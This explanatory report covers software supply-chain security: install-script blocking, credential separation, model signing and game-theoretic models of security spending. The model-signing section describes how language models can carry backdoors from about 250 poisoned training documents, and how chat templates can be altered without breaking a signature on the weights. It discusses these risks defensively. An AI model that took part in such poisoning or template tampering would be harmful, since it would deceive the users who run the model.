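The same search would show a firm which of its products contained the malicious LiteLLM releases. It might miss Trivy, because a list of a product's contents can leave out tools that only ran in its build pipeline. When malware steals credentials within seconds, the search can't undo the theft, but a fast search mainly helps the victim replace the stolen credentials before the thief uses them.

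### Limiting what malicious code can reach

Some defences are designed to limit the harm when malicious code eventually gets in. One is to stop packages from running programs during installation, which npm has done by default since version 12, released in July 2026. GitHub also closed two less obvious routes for running code. npm used to start some compilation steps automatically, even for packages with no install script, and it now blocks these too. A dependency fetched from a code repository could also include a settings file that replaced the Git program used to fetch it, which let the dependency run code even if the user had turned scripts off.

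pnpm had turned install scripts off in January 2025, eighteen months earlier, as the blogger Robert established from dates in npm's registry. On 17 June 2026, three weeks before npm followed, attackers used the scripts to spread more than 286 malicious versions of 57 packages from Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. npm's change would not have stopped the code in chalk and debug, which ran in users' browsers, and it gives no protection in Python, where one of LiteLLM's malicious versions ran whenever Python started.

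A project can also keep publishing credentials away from tests and scans, which run the most outside code, as LiteLLM did after March. The release job should run as little outside code as possible and load no files written by other jobs. After the May attack, TanStack emptied its caches and removed the setting that ran outsiders' code with the project's authority, according to InfoQ. It also pinned each ready-made build step to an exact hash, so that nobody could replace the step by moving its version label, as TeamPCP had done with Trivy.

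Separation takes little effort to maintain once it is in place, but a single powerful credential can undo it, as happened at LiteLLM in October. Each token should therefore grant only the permissions its task needs.

Credential rotation is the last chance to contain a theft, and it fails if defenders miss even one credential, as happened at Grafana Labs in May 2026. The company then set up a central service that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. During its code freeze, it reopened each repository only after fully reviewing it and moving it to this service.

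### Signed models

Developers can sign models much as they sign packages. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore hashes a model or dataset and signs the hash under the publisher's identity. For models with many files, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, defines a signature that covers a hash of every file in the folder. NVIDIA uses this method to sign the models it publishes in its own catalogue. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signature at download is still a manual step, so many users probably skip it.

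*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2025 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares models to software packages. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, the paper proposes signatures and provenance attestations as remedies. A signature would expose a stranger's model published under an abandoned name, and would also reveal any change made to a model in storage.

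A signature protects only the files it covers. Many language models come with a template, a text file that puts the user's words into the form the model expects. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) showed that an attacker can alter the template without breaking a signature that covers only the weights. Signing every file in the release prevents the attack if the user verifies every file before running the model, but publishers on open hubs rarely sign them all.

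Users often run a quantised copy of a model, in which someone has rounded the weights to make the file smaller. Rounding changes the file, so the original developer's signature no longer matches. The person who made the copy can sign it, but the user then has to trust that person too. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap".

Even a complete, valid signature proves only that the file is unchanged since a certain party signed it, not that the weights are harmless. A developer may unknowingly sign a model backdoored by 250 poisoned documents in its training data, and a dishonest supplier may sign a backdoored model on purpose. With a software package, the signature at least leads to source code that people can read. Nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way, so the recipient can be sure who supplied the model but learns almost nothing new about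 how it behaves.

Training records could fill part of this gap. An attestation for a model, signed by the training platform, would list the hashes of its datasets, the training program and any base model. A recipient could then confirm that a supplier had used the dataset it claimed. But the record would be just as accurate for a poisoned dataset as for a clean one, much like TanStack's attestations.

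Such a record is also hard to check by repeating the training. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that training involves randomness and depends on the hardware, so a second run may produce different weights from the same data. The paper also finds no efficient way to link a statement about training data to the resulting model. For a large model, a second run would also be extremely expensive. A recipient would therefore have to trust the training platform's record without the independent rebuild that is possible for software.

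Records of a model's origins would probably be most useful after someone discovers a poisoned dataset or model. Nguyen and colleagues report that developers trained 24 models from one flagged model. With reliable records, a hub could find all 24 and warn their users. A format for such records already exists, as an extension of the bill of materials, but Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

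## How much should a defender spend against an attacker who adapts?

Every defence takes money or staff time, so a firm has to decide when more protection stops being worth it. The usual starting point is a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. In their model, the attacker does not react to what the firm does. If the attacker can react, the best level of spending may be several times higher, or zero.

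### The Gordon–Loeb model

Let L be the firm's loss from a breach, v its vulnerability (the probability of a breach if it spends nothing more), and z the amount it spends. Spending lowers the breach probability to S(z, v), so the firm's total expected cost is

S(z, v) × L + z.

The firm should spend until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when −L × dS/dz = 1.

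As an invented example, suppose a breach would cost a firm L = $4 million and has probability v = 0.5 if the firm spends nothing on security. Spending z dollars lowers that probability to S = v/(az + 1), with a = 0.00001 per dollar. The first $100,000 halves the breach probability to 25%, and the next $100,000 lowers it to about 17%. The firm's total cost is its expected loss plus its spending, or 2,000,000/(az + 1) + z. This is lowest when (az + 1)² = avL = 20, so the firm should spend about $347,000. The breach probability is then about 11%, the expected loss is $447,000, and the total cost is $794,000, compared with $2 million if the firm spends nothing.

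Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that the firm should never spend more than vL/e, or about 37% of its initial expected loss. Here the limit is about $736,000, and the firm spends less than half of that. Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two families of formulas, one of which includes the formula in this example. In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) credit later researchers with extending it to every S that is log-convex in z, meaning that each extra dollar cuts the remaining breach probability by the same percentage as the previous dollar or a smaller one.

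To prove the bound, let h be the proportional cut in S from the last dollar spent. Each earlier dollar cut S by at least that proportion, so S is at most v × e^(−hz). At the best level of spending, h × S × L = 1. Multiplying both sides by z gives z = hz × S × L, which is at most vL × hz × e^(−hz). Since x × e^(−x) is at most 1/e, z is at most vL/e.

The 37% rule fails for defences that achieve little until they are nearly complete. Credential rotation is one, because an intruder needs only one credential that the firm missed. A firm that applied the rule to rotation might stop just before the work began to reduce the risk much.

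### When the attacker can respond

Now suppose the attacker can see how well the firm is protected, can try once, and gains $400,000 from a success. S is now the probability that an attempt succeeds. The attacker goes ahead only if S × $400,000 is more than the attempt costs.

If an attempt costs $30,000, the attacker gives up once S falls to 7.5%, which requires the firm to spend about $567,000. By Gordon and Loeb's reasoning, the firm should stop at $347,000, because the next $220,000 lowers its expected loss by only $147,000. But the extra spending also deters the attacker, which removes the remaining $300,000 of expected loss. The firm's total cost is then $567,000 instead of $794,000.

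If an attempt costs $20,000, the firm has to spend $900,000 to push S down to 5% and deter the attacker. Spending $347,000 and accepting the attack is better, because its expected total cost is $794,000. As attempts get cheaper, the firm's best spending rises until it reaches $794,000, when an attempt costs about $22,400, and then drops at once to $347,000.

### Attackers who try again

In Ebel and Mitra's Stackelberg game, the firm spends first and the attacker then decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of y attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y. The attacker chooses y to maximize G × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy, where G is the gain from getting in.

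They prove that the firm's best decision is always to go "all in", spend "some", or spend nothing. Going "all in" means spending just enough to deter the attacker, an amount they call the price of deterrence. Spending "some" makes a breach less likely but leaves the attack worthwhile for the attacker.

Applying their formulas to the same invented firm shows how much repeated attempts matter.

| Cost of an attempt | Best spending if the attacker can try once | Best spending if the attacker can keep trying |
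|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $567,000 | $592,000 |
| $20,000 | $347,000 | $925,000 |
| $5,100 | $347,000 | $3,850,000 |
| $4,800 | $347,000 | $0 |

At $20,000 an attempt, falling back to $347,000 is now a bad choice, because the attacker would try about seven times and get in with a probability of 58%, bringing the firm's total cost to about $2.7 million. Deterrence is much cheaper at $925,000, which is slightly more than the earlier $900,000 because the model allows fractional attempts. When an attempt costs only $4,800, deterrence would cost more than the breach itself, and spending less would hardly slow the attacker down. Spending "some" is best only when an attempt costs between about $4,800 and $5,000.

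Ebel and Mitra conclude that Gordon and Loeb's model generally sets security spending too low. In one of their examples, a breach costs the firm $100,000 and gains the attacker $70,000, and an attempt costs the attacker $3,500. If the firm's initial vulnerability is just under 65%, Ebel and Mitra's formulas give an optimal spend of about $95,000, while the Gordon–Loeb formula gives about $15,500. Just above 65%, they find it best to spend nothing, so the Gordon–Loeb figure is too high. Above about 92%, they find it best to spend a few hundred dollars.

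A firm can also misjudge its defences by counting attempted attacks. In the $20,000 case, the attacker makes about four attempts if the firm spends nothing, seven if it spends $293,000, and none if it spends $925,000. Attempts increase at first because the attacker needs more tries to break in and still expects to profit.

### Finding the flaw first

Two models from 2026 treat security as a race to find a flaw. In one, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender chooses how much to spend on testing and on incident response. Testing finds and fixes flaws before anyone exploits them, at an average rate m. Incident response ends break-ins at a rate μ. The attacker sees both rates and decides how hard to search for flaws.

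If the defender finds the flaw first, nothing happens. If the attacker does, the attacker gains a fixed amount for each unit of time until the repair. Searching is worthwhile only if the first bit of effort earns more than it costs, and what it earns is proportional to 1/(m × μ). The main theorem follows from this. The attacker gives up when

m × μ ≥ θ,

where θ is the value of access per unit of time, multiplied by how productive the attacker's searching is and divided by what searching costs. Below that threshold, the probability of a break-in is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

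Majumdar and Chavan's main example has θ = 4 and both rates starting at 1. If the unit of time is a week, the formula gives these results:

| Change | Probability of a break-in | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 weeks |
| Testing twice as fast | 29% | 0.29 weeks |
| Repair twice as fast | 29% | 0.15 weeks |
| Both twice as fast | 0% | 0 weeks |

Doubling the rate of testing or the rate of repair makes break-ins equally rare, but faster repair also makes each one shorter, so repair is the better investment if the two cost the same. If repair gets cheaper, a defender who is already paying for both should move money from testing to repair while keeping m × μ unchanged. Break-ins are then as common as before but end sooner. In one of the paper's examples, a defender who can pay for faster repair has the same 58% chance of a break-in as one who can pay only for testing,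 but spends less than half as much time compromised on average.

Depending on prices, the defender's best choice may be to buy neither defense, one, both, or enough to deter the attacker. The best level of spending doesn't jump as it does in Ebel and Mitra's model, because money buys protection differently in the two models. A real firm therefore shouldn't assume that its best budget will drop suddenly at some critical attack cost.

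The paper also proves that a defender will eventually repair every flaw in a fixed, finite set if each has some lasting chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. If the set keeps growing, each flaw may still be repaired eventually, but others may always remain. Software that keeps taking in new releases is closer to the second case.

Majumdar and Chavan model flaws in AI systems, not package releases, and call their parameters "illustrative rather than calibrated". They assume that the attacker gains with time, which is only partly true of supply-chain attacks. A malicious release in a registry reaches new victims each hour it stays up, but if a single victim's credentials are copied within seconds, ending the break-in an hour sooner may prevent no further harm. They also assume that a defender who finds a flaw first has dealt with it, but LiteLLM's team had found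 their exposed master key and never revoked it.

### Is it safer to hide how a system works?

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model who finds a flaw first when some systems are open to inspection and others are closed. Well-meaning hackers report the flaws they find, while malicious hackers exploit or sell them. Each hacker picks one system to examine, and more skilled hackers are more likely to be first. Both groups are equally skilled, but malicious hackers tend to gain more from being first. In the model, only closed systems take time and effort to examine.

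Suppose two equally skilled hackers each expect the other to examine the open system. Finding a flaw is worth $50,000 to a malicious hacker and $5,000 to a well-meaning one, and examining the closed system costs $10,000. The malicious hacker can expect $25,000 from competing over the open system and $40,000 from examining the closed one alone, so they choose the closed one. The well-meaning hacker would lose $5,000 by examining the closed system, so closing it mostly keeps out the people who would have helped.

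The paper's main theorem extends this to many systems of differing value and a large, uncertain number of hackers. If there are enough hackers, and malicious ones are sufficiently more likely than well-meaning ones to have very strong motives, then a well-meaning hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in any open system than in any closed one, and a malicious hacker is less likely to be.

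The theorem's need for enough hackers is a serious limit. With fewer, its firm conclusion applies only to systems where somebody finds a flaw, and a closed system may be safer because nobody looks. For example, suppose hackers find flaws in 10% of closed systems and 90% of open ones, and the finder is malicious in 80% of the closed cases and 20% of the open ones. Malicious hackers then find the flaws in 8% of closed systems but 18% of open ones. Park and Park note that if an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%. For an obscure package that attracts an average of 0.1 hackers, the chance would be about 90%.

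Their proof also requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free, and the model ends when someone finds the flaw. Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than developers can fix them, so after a well-meaning hacker reports a flaw, a malicious one may find it before developers fix it.

For supply-chain attacks, the model's biggest gap is that it assumes the flaws already exist, when an attacker can also plant them. The openness of XZ Utils helped Jia Tan plant a backdoor and helped Andres Freund trace it. A model of who finds an accidental flaw can't be used to compare those two effects.

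### Dividing the budget across a pipeline

A firm also has to decide where in its pipeline to spend. An attack graph shows which steps an attacker can reach from which others. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems*, give each step its own loss and an effectiveness κ, which measures how much protection a unit of money buys. Spending x on a step multiplies the attacker's chance of passing it by e^(−κx). The firm divides its budget first, and the attacker then takes the route with the highest expected loss, so the firm tries to make that loss as small as possible.

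In an example pipeline, an intruder must get through the test job to reach the release job. A break-in at the test job costs the firm $100,000, and one at the release job costs another $900,000. Without protection, the intruder always succeeds at both. Each $100,000 spent on the test job divides the chance of getting through it by about 2.7 (κ = 1). The release job runs much less outside code and is easier to protect, so each $100,000 spent there divides the chance by about 20 (κ = 3). The firm has $200,000 to spend on protection.

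| Where the money goes | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| All on the test job | $135,000 |
| All on the release job | $102,000 |
| $104,000 on the test job, $96,000 on the release job | $53,000 |

Money spent on the first step also protects everything behind it, so if both steps had the same κ, the firm should spend its whole budget there. Oruganti and colleagues show that, for two steps in a row, a defender should spend money on the second only if the first step's loss is less than (κ₂/κ₁ − 1) times the second's. Here the first step's loss is $100,000, far below the threshold of $1.8 million, so the firm should divide its budget between the two steps.

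When an attacker has several routes, spending more to defend one eventually stops helping because the attacker takes another. In one example of an industrial control system with two ways in, the best plan puts about 59% of the budget into defending the two entrances and nearly all the rest into a single step further inside.

In the model, a design change that adds a way into the system raises the expected loss even if the firm adjusts its spending, because all the old routes remain. A security scanner such as Trivy adds a way in unless the firm keeps it away from credentials.

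In *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012) assume nearly the opposite about inner defences. In their model, protection matters only at the point of attack, and a break-in then spreads to dependent assets however well the firm has protected them. This model fits LiteLLM's pipeline in March 2026, where one environment held everything. Oruganti and colleagues' model better describes a pipeline with separate jobs, so a firm partly determines which model fits by how it divides its pipeline.

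Letchford and Vorobeychik also show that valuing each asset separately can lead to large losses. Suppose a firm has 100 components, each worth $10,000, and a break-in at one shared component spreads to the other 99. If protecting a component costs $20,000, none seems worth protecting when valued separately, and the attacker destroys all $1 million through the shared one. Protecting just that component would limit the damage to $10,000. They prove that the loss from this mistake can grow in proportion to the number of assets.

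Avoiding it requires an accurate map of dependencies. A thousand components form almost 500,000 pairs, so a firm that is wrong about just one pair in 1,000 has about 500 errors in its map.

### What can a defender estimate?

A firm can usually find out what a defence costs and which steps it protects. Probabilities and losses are much harder to estimate. Oruganti and colleagues took their starting probabilities from a standard system for scoring software flaws and chose the losses subjectively, according to how critical each part was to safety.

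Even the basic breach probability is uncertain. A firm that has gone ten years without a breach can be 95% confident only that its yearly risk is below about 26%, assuming the risk has stayed the same. If a breach would cost $4 million and spending works as in the first example, the best yearly budget could be anything from nothing to $222,000.

Another problem is that firms can measure detection rates only for attacks that someone found. Detection times for those attacks ranged from under half an hour for TanStack to about nine months for SolarWinds. Their average would give little information about the next attack and none about any that are still hidden.

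The effort an attack takes varies even more. Attackers spent weeks preparing the axios attack and years preparing the one on XZ Utils, but a script can upload dozens of look-alike packages in under an hour. Incident reports rarely estimate what an attack cost. Ebel and Mitra add that either side may gain by spreading false estimates.

How much these errors matter depends on the model. In the Gordon–Loeb example, suppose spending is half as effective as the firm believes. The firm should have spent $432,000 instead of $347,000, but the mistake raises its total cost by only about 1%. Errors can matter much more when the firm is trying to deter the attacker. Suppose the firm thinks an attempt costs the attacker $30,000 and spends $592,000 on defense, but the true cost is $20,000 and the attacker can keep trying. The attacker then gets in with a probability of one third, and the firm's total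 cost is about $1.9 million instead of $925,000. The opposite mistake wastes only about $333,000. A firm that aims to deter an attacker should therefore leave a generous margin, and one that can't afford the margin may do better not to rely on deterrence.

For most users of a popular package, deterrence isn't realistic. Ebel and Mitra assume that each attempt costs the same, and they leave large fixed costs to future work. But a supply-chain attacker's main cost is compromising the supplier. In the earlier profit calculation, that cost came to about $60 for each machine worth robbing. Deterring an attacker who could make a single attempt at that price would cost the example firm about $333 million.

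An attacker is unlikely to stop targeting axios because one of its many users has improved its defences. For that user, the Gordon–Loeb assumption that the attacker doesn't react is nearly true, and the sensible aim is to limit the damage. Models with adaptive attackers are a better fit for maintainers, registries and the few customers whom a spy would single out after the first break-in. A maintainer or registry can make the whole attack unprofitable, although most of the savings go to other organisations.

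## Why do connected organisations spend too little, or too much?

When a maintainer stops an attack, most of the savings go to users who paid nothing for the protection. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on someone else an externality. A maintainer who considers only their own losses will usually spend too little. When protection works by sending the attacker to a weaker target, firms may spend too much, because each ignores the harm it causes to others.

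### Two firms that can infect each other

Protection is worth less to a firm if its partners can still infect it. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) showed in *Interdependent Security* that identical firms may therefore all buy protection or all go without, and that both outcomes can be stable.

Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta. The bag passed through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it.

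Two software firms that install each other's packages are in a similar position. Suppose a breach costs either firm L = $1 million. An unprotected firm has a p = 20% chance of being compromised directly and a q = 30% chance of infecting its partner. Protection costs c = $170,000 and prevents a direct compromise, but it doesn't stop malicious code that arrives in the partner's packages. A second breach does no further harm, so if neither firm has protection, each expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL = $440,000. The table shows the expected cost to each firm, A and B.

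| | B protects itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects itself** | A: $170,000 (c); B: $170,000 (c) | A: $470,000 (c + qL); B: $200,000 (pL) |
| **A does not** | A: $200,000 (pL); B: $470,000 (c + qL) | A: $440,000; B: $440,000 |

If B has protection, A avoids a loss of $200,000 by buying it too. If B has none, A avoids a loss of only pL(1 − q) = $140,000, because there is a 30% chance that B would infect A anyway. The outcome therefore depends on the price:

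- Below $140,000, both firms buy protection whatever the other does.
- Between $140,000 and $200,000, each firm does best to copy the other. At $170,000, both protecting and neither protecting are Nash equilibria. The first costs each firm $170,000 and the second $440,000.
- Above $200,000, neither firm buys protection. At $250,000, each still expects to lose $440,000, although both would gain if both paid.

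If protection costs $170,000, the firms only need to trust each other, because neither gains by backing out once it expects the other to buy. At $250,000 a promise isn't enough, because a firm that breaks it saves $50,000. The firms would then need a binding contract or an outside rule, and they would gain from one at any price of protection up to $440,000.

### More partners

In the airline example, adding more airlines slightly reduces the danger from the others, because each dangerous bag goes to only one of them. With the same 30% risk, an airline that screens its own bags would expect to lose $300,000 to bags from the others if there were only one other, unprotected airline, and about $259,000 if there were very many.

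A malicious release can go to every user at once, so a firm with more partners faces more danger. If each unprotected partner independently has a 30% chance of infecting a firm, the firm's own protection is worth $200,000 × 0.7^k, where k is the number of unprotected partners. With ten, that is about $5,600. Kunreuther and Heal note that in a computer network, the incentive to buy protection can approach zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

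If a few firms buy protection, the rest will sometimes follow. Suppose five firms are connected in this way and protection costs each of them $90,000. If none has it, protection is worth only about $48,000 to each firm, because the other four could still infect it. Suppose two firms buy it anyway, perhaps because a large customer insists. Each of the other three then has only two unprotected partners, so protection is worth $98,000 to it, and all three buy. If only one firm had bought protection, it would have been worth only about $69,000 to each of the others, and they would not have followed. Kunreuther and Heal, following the economist Thomas Schelling, call this "tipping".

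These figures are for an infection that passes from one firm to another only once. A worm such as Shai-Hulud keeps spreading, so a protected firm could catch it from one partner and pass it to another. A few careful firms would then protect the others less than they do in the example.

A firm can also reduce the damage from a breach instead of its probability, for example by keeping good backups. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, a 2008 conference paper, studies how people divide their money between protection, which also helps others, and self-insurance such as backups, which helps only the buyer. Suppose backups cut firm A's loss from $1 million to $600,000. Protection is now worth at most $120,000 to A, so A no longer buys it at $170,000. A may be better off, but without that protection it could infect its partner, B.

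### Does security depend on the total, the weakest or the best effort?

The two-firm game treats protection as something a firm either has or lacks. In practice people choose how much effort to make, and their efforts can combine in different ways. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three:

- **Total effort.** Security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Shared code review is roughly like this, because each extra hour of reading makes it more likely that someone will notice malicious code.
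- **Weakest link.** Security depends on the smallest effort. If several maintainers can each publish a release, an attacker needs only the credential of the most careless one.
- **Best effort.** Security depends on the largest effort. One good scanner can alert a registry, which then removes a malicious release for everyone.

For example, suppose firm A would lose $360,000 from a malicious release and firm B would lose $1 million. If the effort that counts is worth x dollars, the chance of a breach is 1/(1 + x/10,000), so the first $10,000 halves the risk and $90,000 cuts it to 10%. Alone, A would spend $50,000 and B $90,000. The table shows what they do when they share the risk.

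| | What the firms choose | What would be best for them together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | B spends $90,000 and A spends nothing | $107,000 in total |
| Weakest link | Both spend the same amount, at most $50,000 | $72,000 each |
| Best effort | B spends $90,000, or A spends $50,000 | $107,000 by one firm |

In the total-effort case, A spends nothing because B has already spent more than A would have spent alone. A is free riding, which means benefiting from protection that someone else pays for. B stops at $90,000 because it counts only its own losses.

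Adding more users doesn't increase total spending. A hundred firms like A would together spend $50,000, the same as one would alone, although $590,000 would be best for the group. This may help explain why XZ Utils depended for years on one unpaid maintainer.

In the weakest-link case, neither firm gains by spending more than the other, so any equal amount, including zero, could be an equilibrium. If the firms are identical, the highest of these equilibria is the best outcome for the group. But when firms differ, a larger group is more likely to include a member that finds security expensive or has little to lose, and Varian shows that this makes the whole system less reliable. Even if all 39 maintainers behind an average npm package were equally careful and each had only a 1% chance of losing a credential in a year, the chance that at least one of them would lose one is about one in three.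 Varian's formula leaves out this accumulation of risk because it counts only the smallest effort.

For best effort, Varian says that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. The example also has a second equilibrium, in which A already runs a $50,000 scanner and B relies on it. B then expects to lose about $167,000, while running a better scanner would bring its total cost to $190,000. In the total-effort case B would top up A's spending, but here a second scanner is useful only if it is better than the first. Everyone could therefore end up relying on a mediocre scanner run by a firm with little at stake. Public detection on npm seems to do better, probably because security companies win customers by being the first to report an attack.

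Total spending also depends on who moves first. In the total-effort case, suppose B announces first that it will spend nothing. A then has to spend $50,000. The chance of a breach rises from 10% to about 17%, but B's total cost still falls from $190,000 to $167,000. A large company that makes clear it won't pay for code review can therefore push the work onto smaller users. Varian advises letting the party with less to gain move first. In this case that is A, which would spend nothing, and B would spend its full $90,000.

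In the weakest-link case, taking turns helps. The first firm can safely spend $50,000 because it knows the other will match it.

### When protection sends the attacker elsewhere

In the examples above, the danger doesn't depend on who is easiest to attack. Suppose instead that an attacker will certainly strike one of two identical firms, and picks whichever has spent less on protection. The attack costs its victim L = $1 million. Spending affects only which firm is attacked, not whether the attack happens or how much harm it does.

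No fixed pair of budgets is stable. If both firms spend $300,000, either can avoid the attack by spending one dollar more. But as spending approaches $1 million, a firm does better to spend nothing and accept the attack. In equilibrium, each firm chooses its budget at random, with every amount from zero to L equally likely. A firm that spends x then suffers the attack with probability 1 − x/L. Its expected total cost is x + (L − x) = L, so no budget in that range is better than any other.

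Each firm spends L/2, or $500,000, on average, and one of them still suffers the attack. Together they expect to lose $2 million, half of it spent on protection. If they agreed to spend nothing, they would lose only $1 million.

Most real protection also stops some attacks or makes them less profitable, so the waste is usually smaller. Diverting an attack can even be useful. If better security at axios drove an attacker to a package with a few hundred users, the attack would do much less harm.

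Protection that attackers can't see doesn't divert them to a particular victim. Kunreuther and Heal mention a study of LoJack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each device helps to protect other people's cars too. Drivers therefore buy too few, the opposite of the problem in the diversion example.

A single user of a popular package can neither deter an attack nor divert it elsewhere, but a maintainer with a strong login may lead an attacker to try another maintainer. Suppliers are therefore more likely than their users to compete wastefully over protection.

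### An attacker who considers the whole network

*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds a deliberate attacker to Kunreuther and Heal's game. Each site in a network decides whether to buy protection, and at the same time the attacker chooses one site to attack, or none. The attacker aims to maximise damage minus the cost of the attack. An attack can harm the chosen site or pass through it to a neighbour.

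Under Chan and colleagues' assumptions, Kunreuther and Heal's two outcomes are no longer stable. If every site had protection, the attacker would give up, and each site would then want to stop paying for protection. If no site had it, the attacker would strike one, and that site would wish it had paid. An equilibrium exists only if the players act unpredictably, as in an inspection game.

Suppose one supplier serves five customers, and a breach would cost any of the six firms $1 million. A direct attack on an unprotected firm has a 50% chance of harming it. If that firm is the supplier, the attack also has a 10% chance of passing to each customer. Protection costs $50,000 and an attack costs the attacker $100,000. A firm's protection stops direct attacks on it but not attacks that come through the supplier.

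| | Supplier | Each customer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage from an attack if unprotected | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Chance that the firm buys protection | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that the attacker chooses it | 10% | 10% |

The attacker holds off the remaining 40% of the time. The supplier buys protection more often than its customers do, although it cares only about its own losses. An attack on the supplier can do twice as much damage as an attack on a customer, so it is worth trying unless the supplier is unprotected at most half as often as a customer is. The attacker's interest in the customers therefore leads the supplier to protect them to some extent.

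This effect isn't always strong enough to produce much protection. Chan and colleagues also tested their model on a map of 27,106 networks that make up the internet, with invented costs. In one version, protection cost only 0.1% of the loss from a breach and also blocked 97.5% of the attacks that arrived through neighbours, yet no network bought it in the equilibria they found. The attacker could make only one attack and spread the risk over so many possible targets that each network preferred to go unprotected. When the researchers varied the costs at random, some networks bought protection.

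The model fits a single targeted break-in better than a worm. It allows one attack, which can move at most once, from the first site to a neighbour, and harms only one of them. The May 2026 worm harmed the projects it infected and used them to reach others. A network that ignored such a worm would be much more likely to be hit than in this experiment.

### Models built for supply chains

In *Cybersecurity investments in the supply chain*, Simon and Omar (2020) studied firms that pay for their own security while other firms in the chain share the benefits. They compared firms that coordinate their spending with firms that decide alone, facing either a strategic or a non-strategic attacker. Firms that decide alone spend too little against a non-strategic attacker, but may spend too little or too much against a strategic one. They are more likely to overspend when an attack does little indirect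 damage to other firms compared with the direct damage to its victim.

In the diversion example, suppose an attack costs its victim $1 million and does $100,000 of indirect damage to the victim's partner. A firm that diverts the attack to its partner saves the difference, $900,000, so each firm spends an average of $450,000 trying to divert it. If the indirect damage were $800,000, diverting the attack would save only $200,000, and each firm would spend an average of $100,000. When indirect damage is large, a firm that stops an attack instead of diverting it also saves its partner a lot of money, but a firm deciding alone ignores that saving. Firms that depend heavily on one another, as many users and suppliers of software do, are therefore more likely to spend too little.

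*Cyber Risk in Supply Chains* (2026), in the journal *Decision Analysis*, models suppliers, retailers and criminals, only some of whom can attack cheaply. The firms know how common each kind of criminal is but not which kind they face, and they choose their prevention and detection in advance. The criminals divide their effort between breaking in and avoiding detection. The paper works out the equilibria when firms act alone, when suppliers and retailers share information with each other, when firms share it only within their own tier, and when a central planner coordinates all the firms.

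In the model, false alarms are part of the cost of detection, and firms don't choose how to respond to alarms. That choice matters a great deal for malicious packages, because removing one can take as long as finding it. A firm could improve its detection and gain little if nobody acted on the results.

Huang, Naghizadeh and Liu (2024), in *Interdependent security games in the Stackelberg style*, modelled a game in which several connected defenders first choose their efforts at the same time, then one or more attackers observe these choices and respond. The researchers compared this with a game in which everyone moves at once. In their model, attackers respond to stronger defences by trying harder.

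Suppose an attacker answers every extra hour of defence with half an hour of attack, and each hour of attack cancels half an hour of defence. Every extra hour of defence then adds only 45 minutes of protection. A defender who moves at the same time as the attacker ignores this loss because they take the attacker's effort as given. A defender who moves first expects each unit of protection to take a third more effort, and so defends less.

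When the links between defenders are weak enough, moving first makes all of them spend less, free ride less and end up better off. They still spend more than is best for them as a group, because each defender's effort provokes the attackers to try harder against everyone, and each defender ignores the harm this does to the others. Huang and colleagues describe this as turning "allies into adversaries".

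Stronger links can have the opposite effect on a firm that relies heavily on someone else's security. Huang and colleagues give the example of a small software company that runs its services on a larger company's infrastructure. When the defenders move first, the larger company spends less, so the small one has to spend more and ends up worse off. The attacker may also try harder. A small company in this position should be wary of assuming that its provider's security will stay as it is.

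These results depend on the assumption that attackers never give up. In Ebel and Mitra's model, enough spending deters them. If a registry can make an attack unprofitable, Huang and colleagues' warning about overspending may not apply. Huang and colleagues also assume that attackers direct the same effort at every firm, so their model doesn't cover an attacker who targets the weakest one.

### Boysel's model of npm

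The models above take the connections between firms as fixed. In software, people choose many of these connections when they decide which packages to use. In *No Free Lunch For Programmers*, Boysel (2023) modelled this choice for npm packages. Each maintainer decides how much work to put into their own project and which other projects to depend on. A dependency saves work, but any later change to it may break the maintainer's project or introduce a security flaw. The maintainers in the model dislike risk and try to reach their preferred level of quality with as little work as possible.

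A maintainer's choice also affects everyone who depends on their project. Suppose a package would save a maintainer $2,000 worth of work but has a 1% chance of a serious failure that would cost them $10,000. Their expected loss is only $100, so they use the package. If 500 other projects depend on theirs and each would lose $1,000 from the same failure, those projects have a combined expected loss of $5,000. Everyone together would be better off if the maintainer wrote the code themselves, provided they could write it reliably.

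Such failures can also happen without an attack. In March 2016 the maintainer of left-pad, an npm package of 17 lines, suddenly removed it from the registry. Boysel reports that more than 2% of all npm packages stopped working properly until their maintainers could replace left-pad. Some of these maintainers had probably never heard of it, because their packages depended on it only through other packages.

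Boysel studied a sample of npm projects with records of when developers contributed work and when projects added dependencies. He first looked for patterns in these decisions, then estimated a model of how maintainers make them. He used the model to simulate smaller fluctuations in project quality, more risk-averse developers, and the removal of key projects. In the simulation, removing less than 1% of the core projects reduced the overall quality of the remaining ones by more than 5%.

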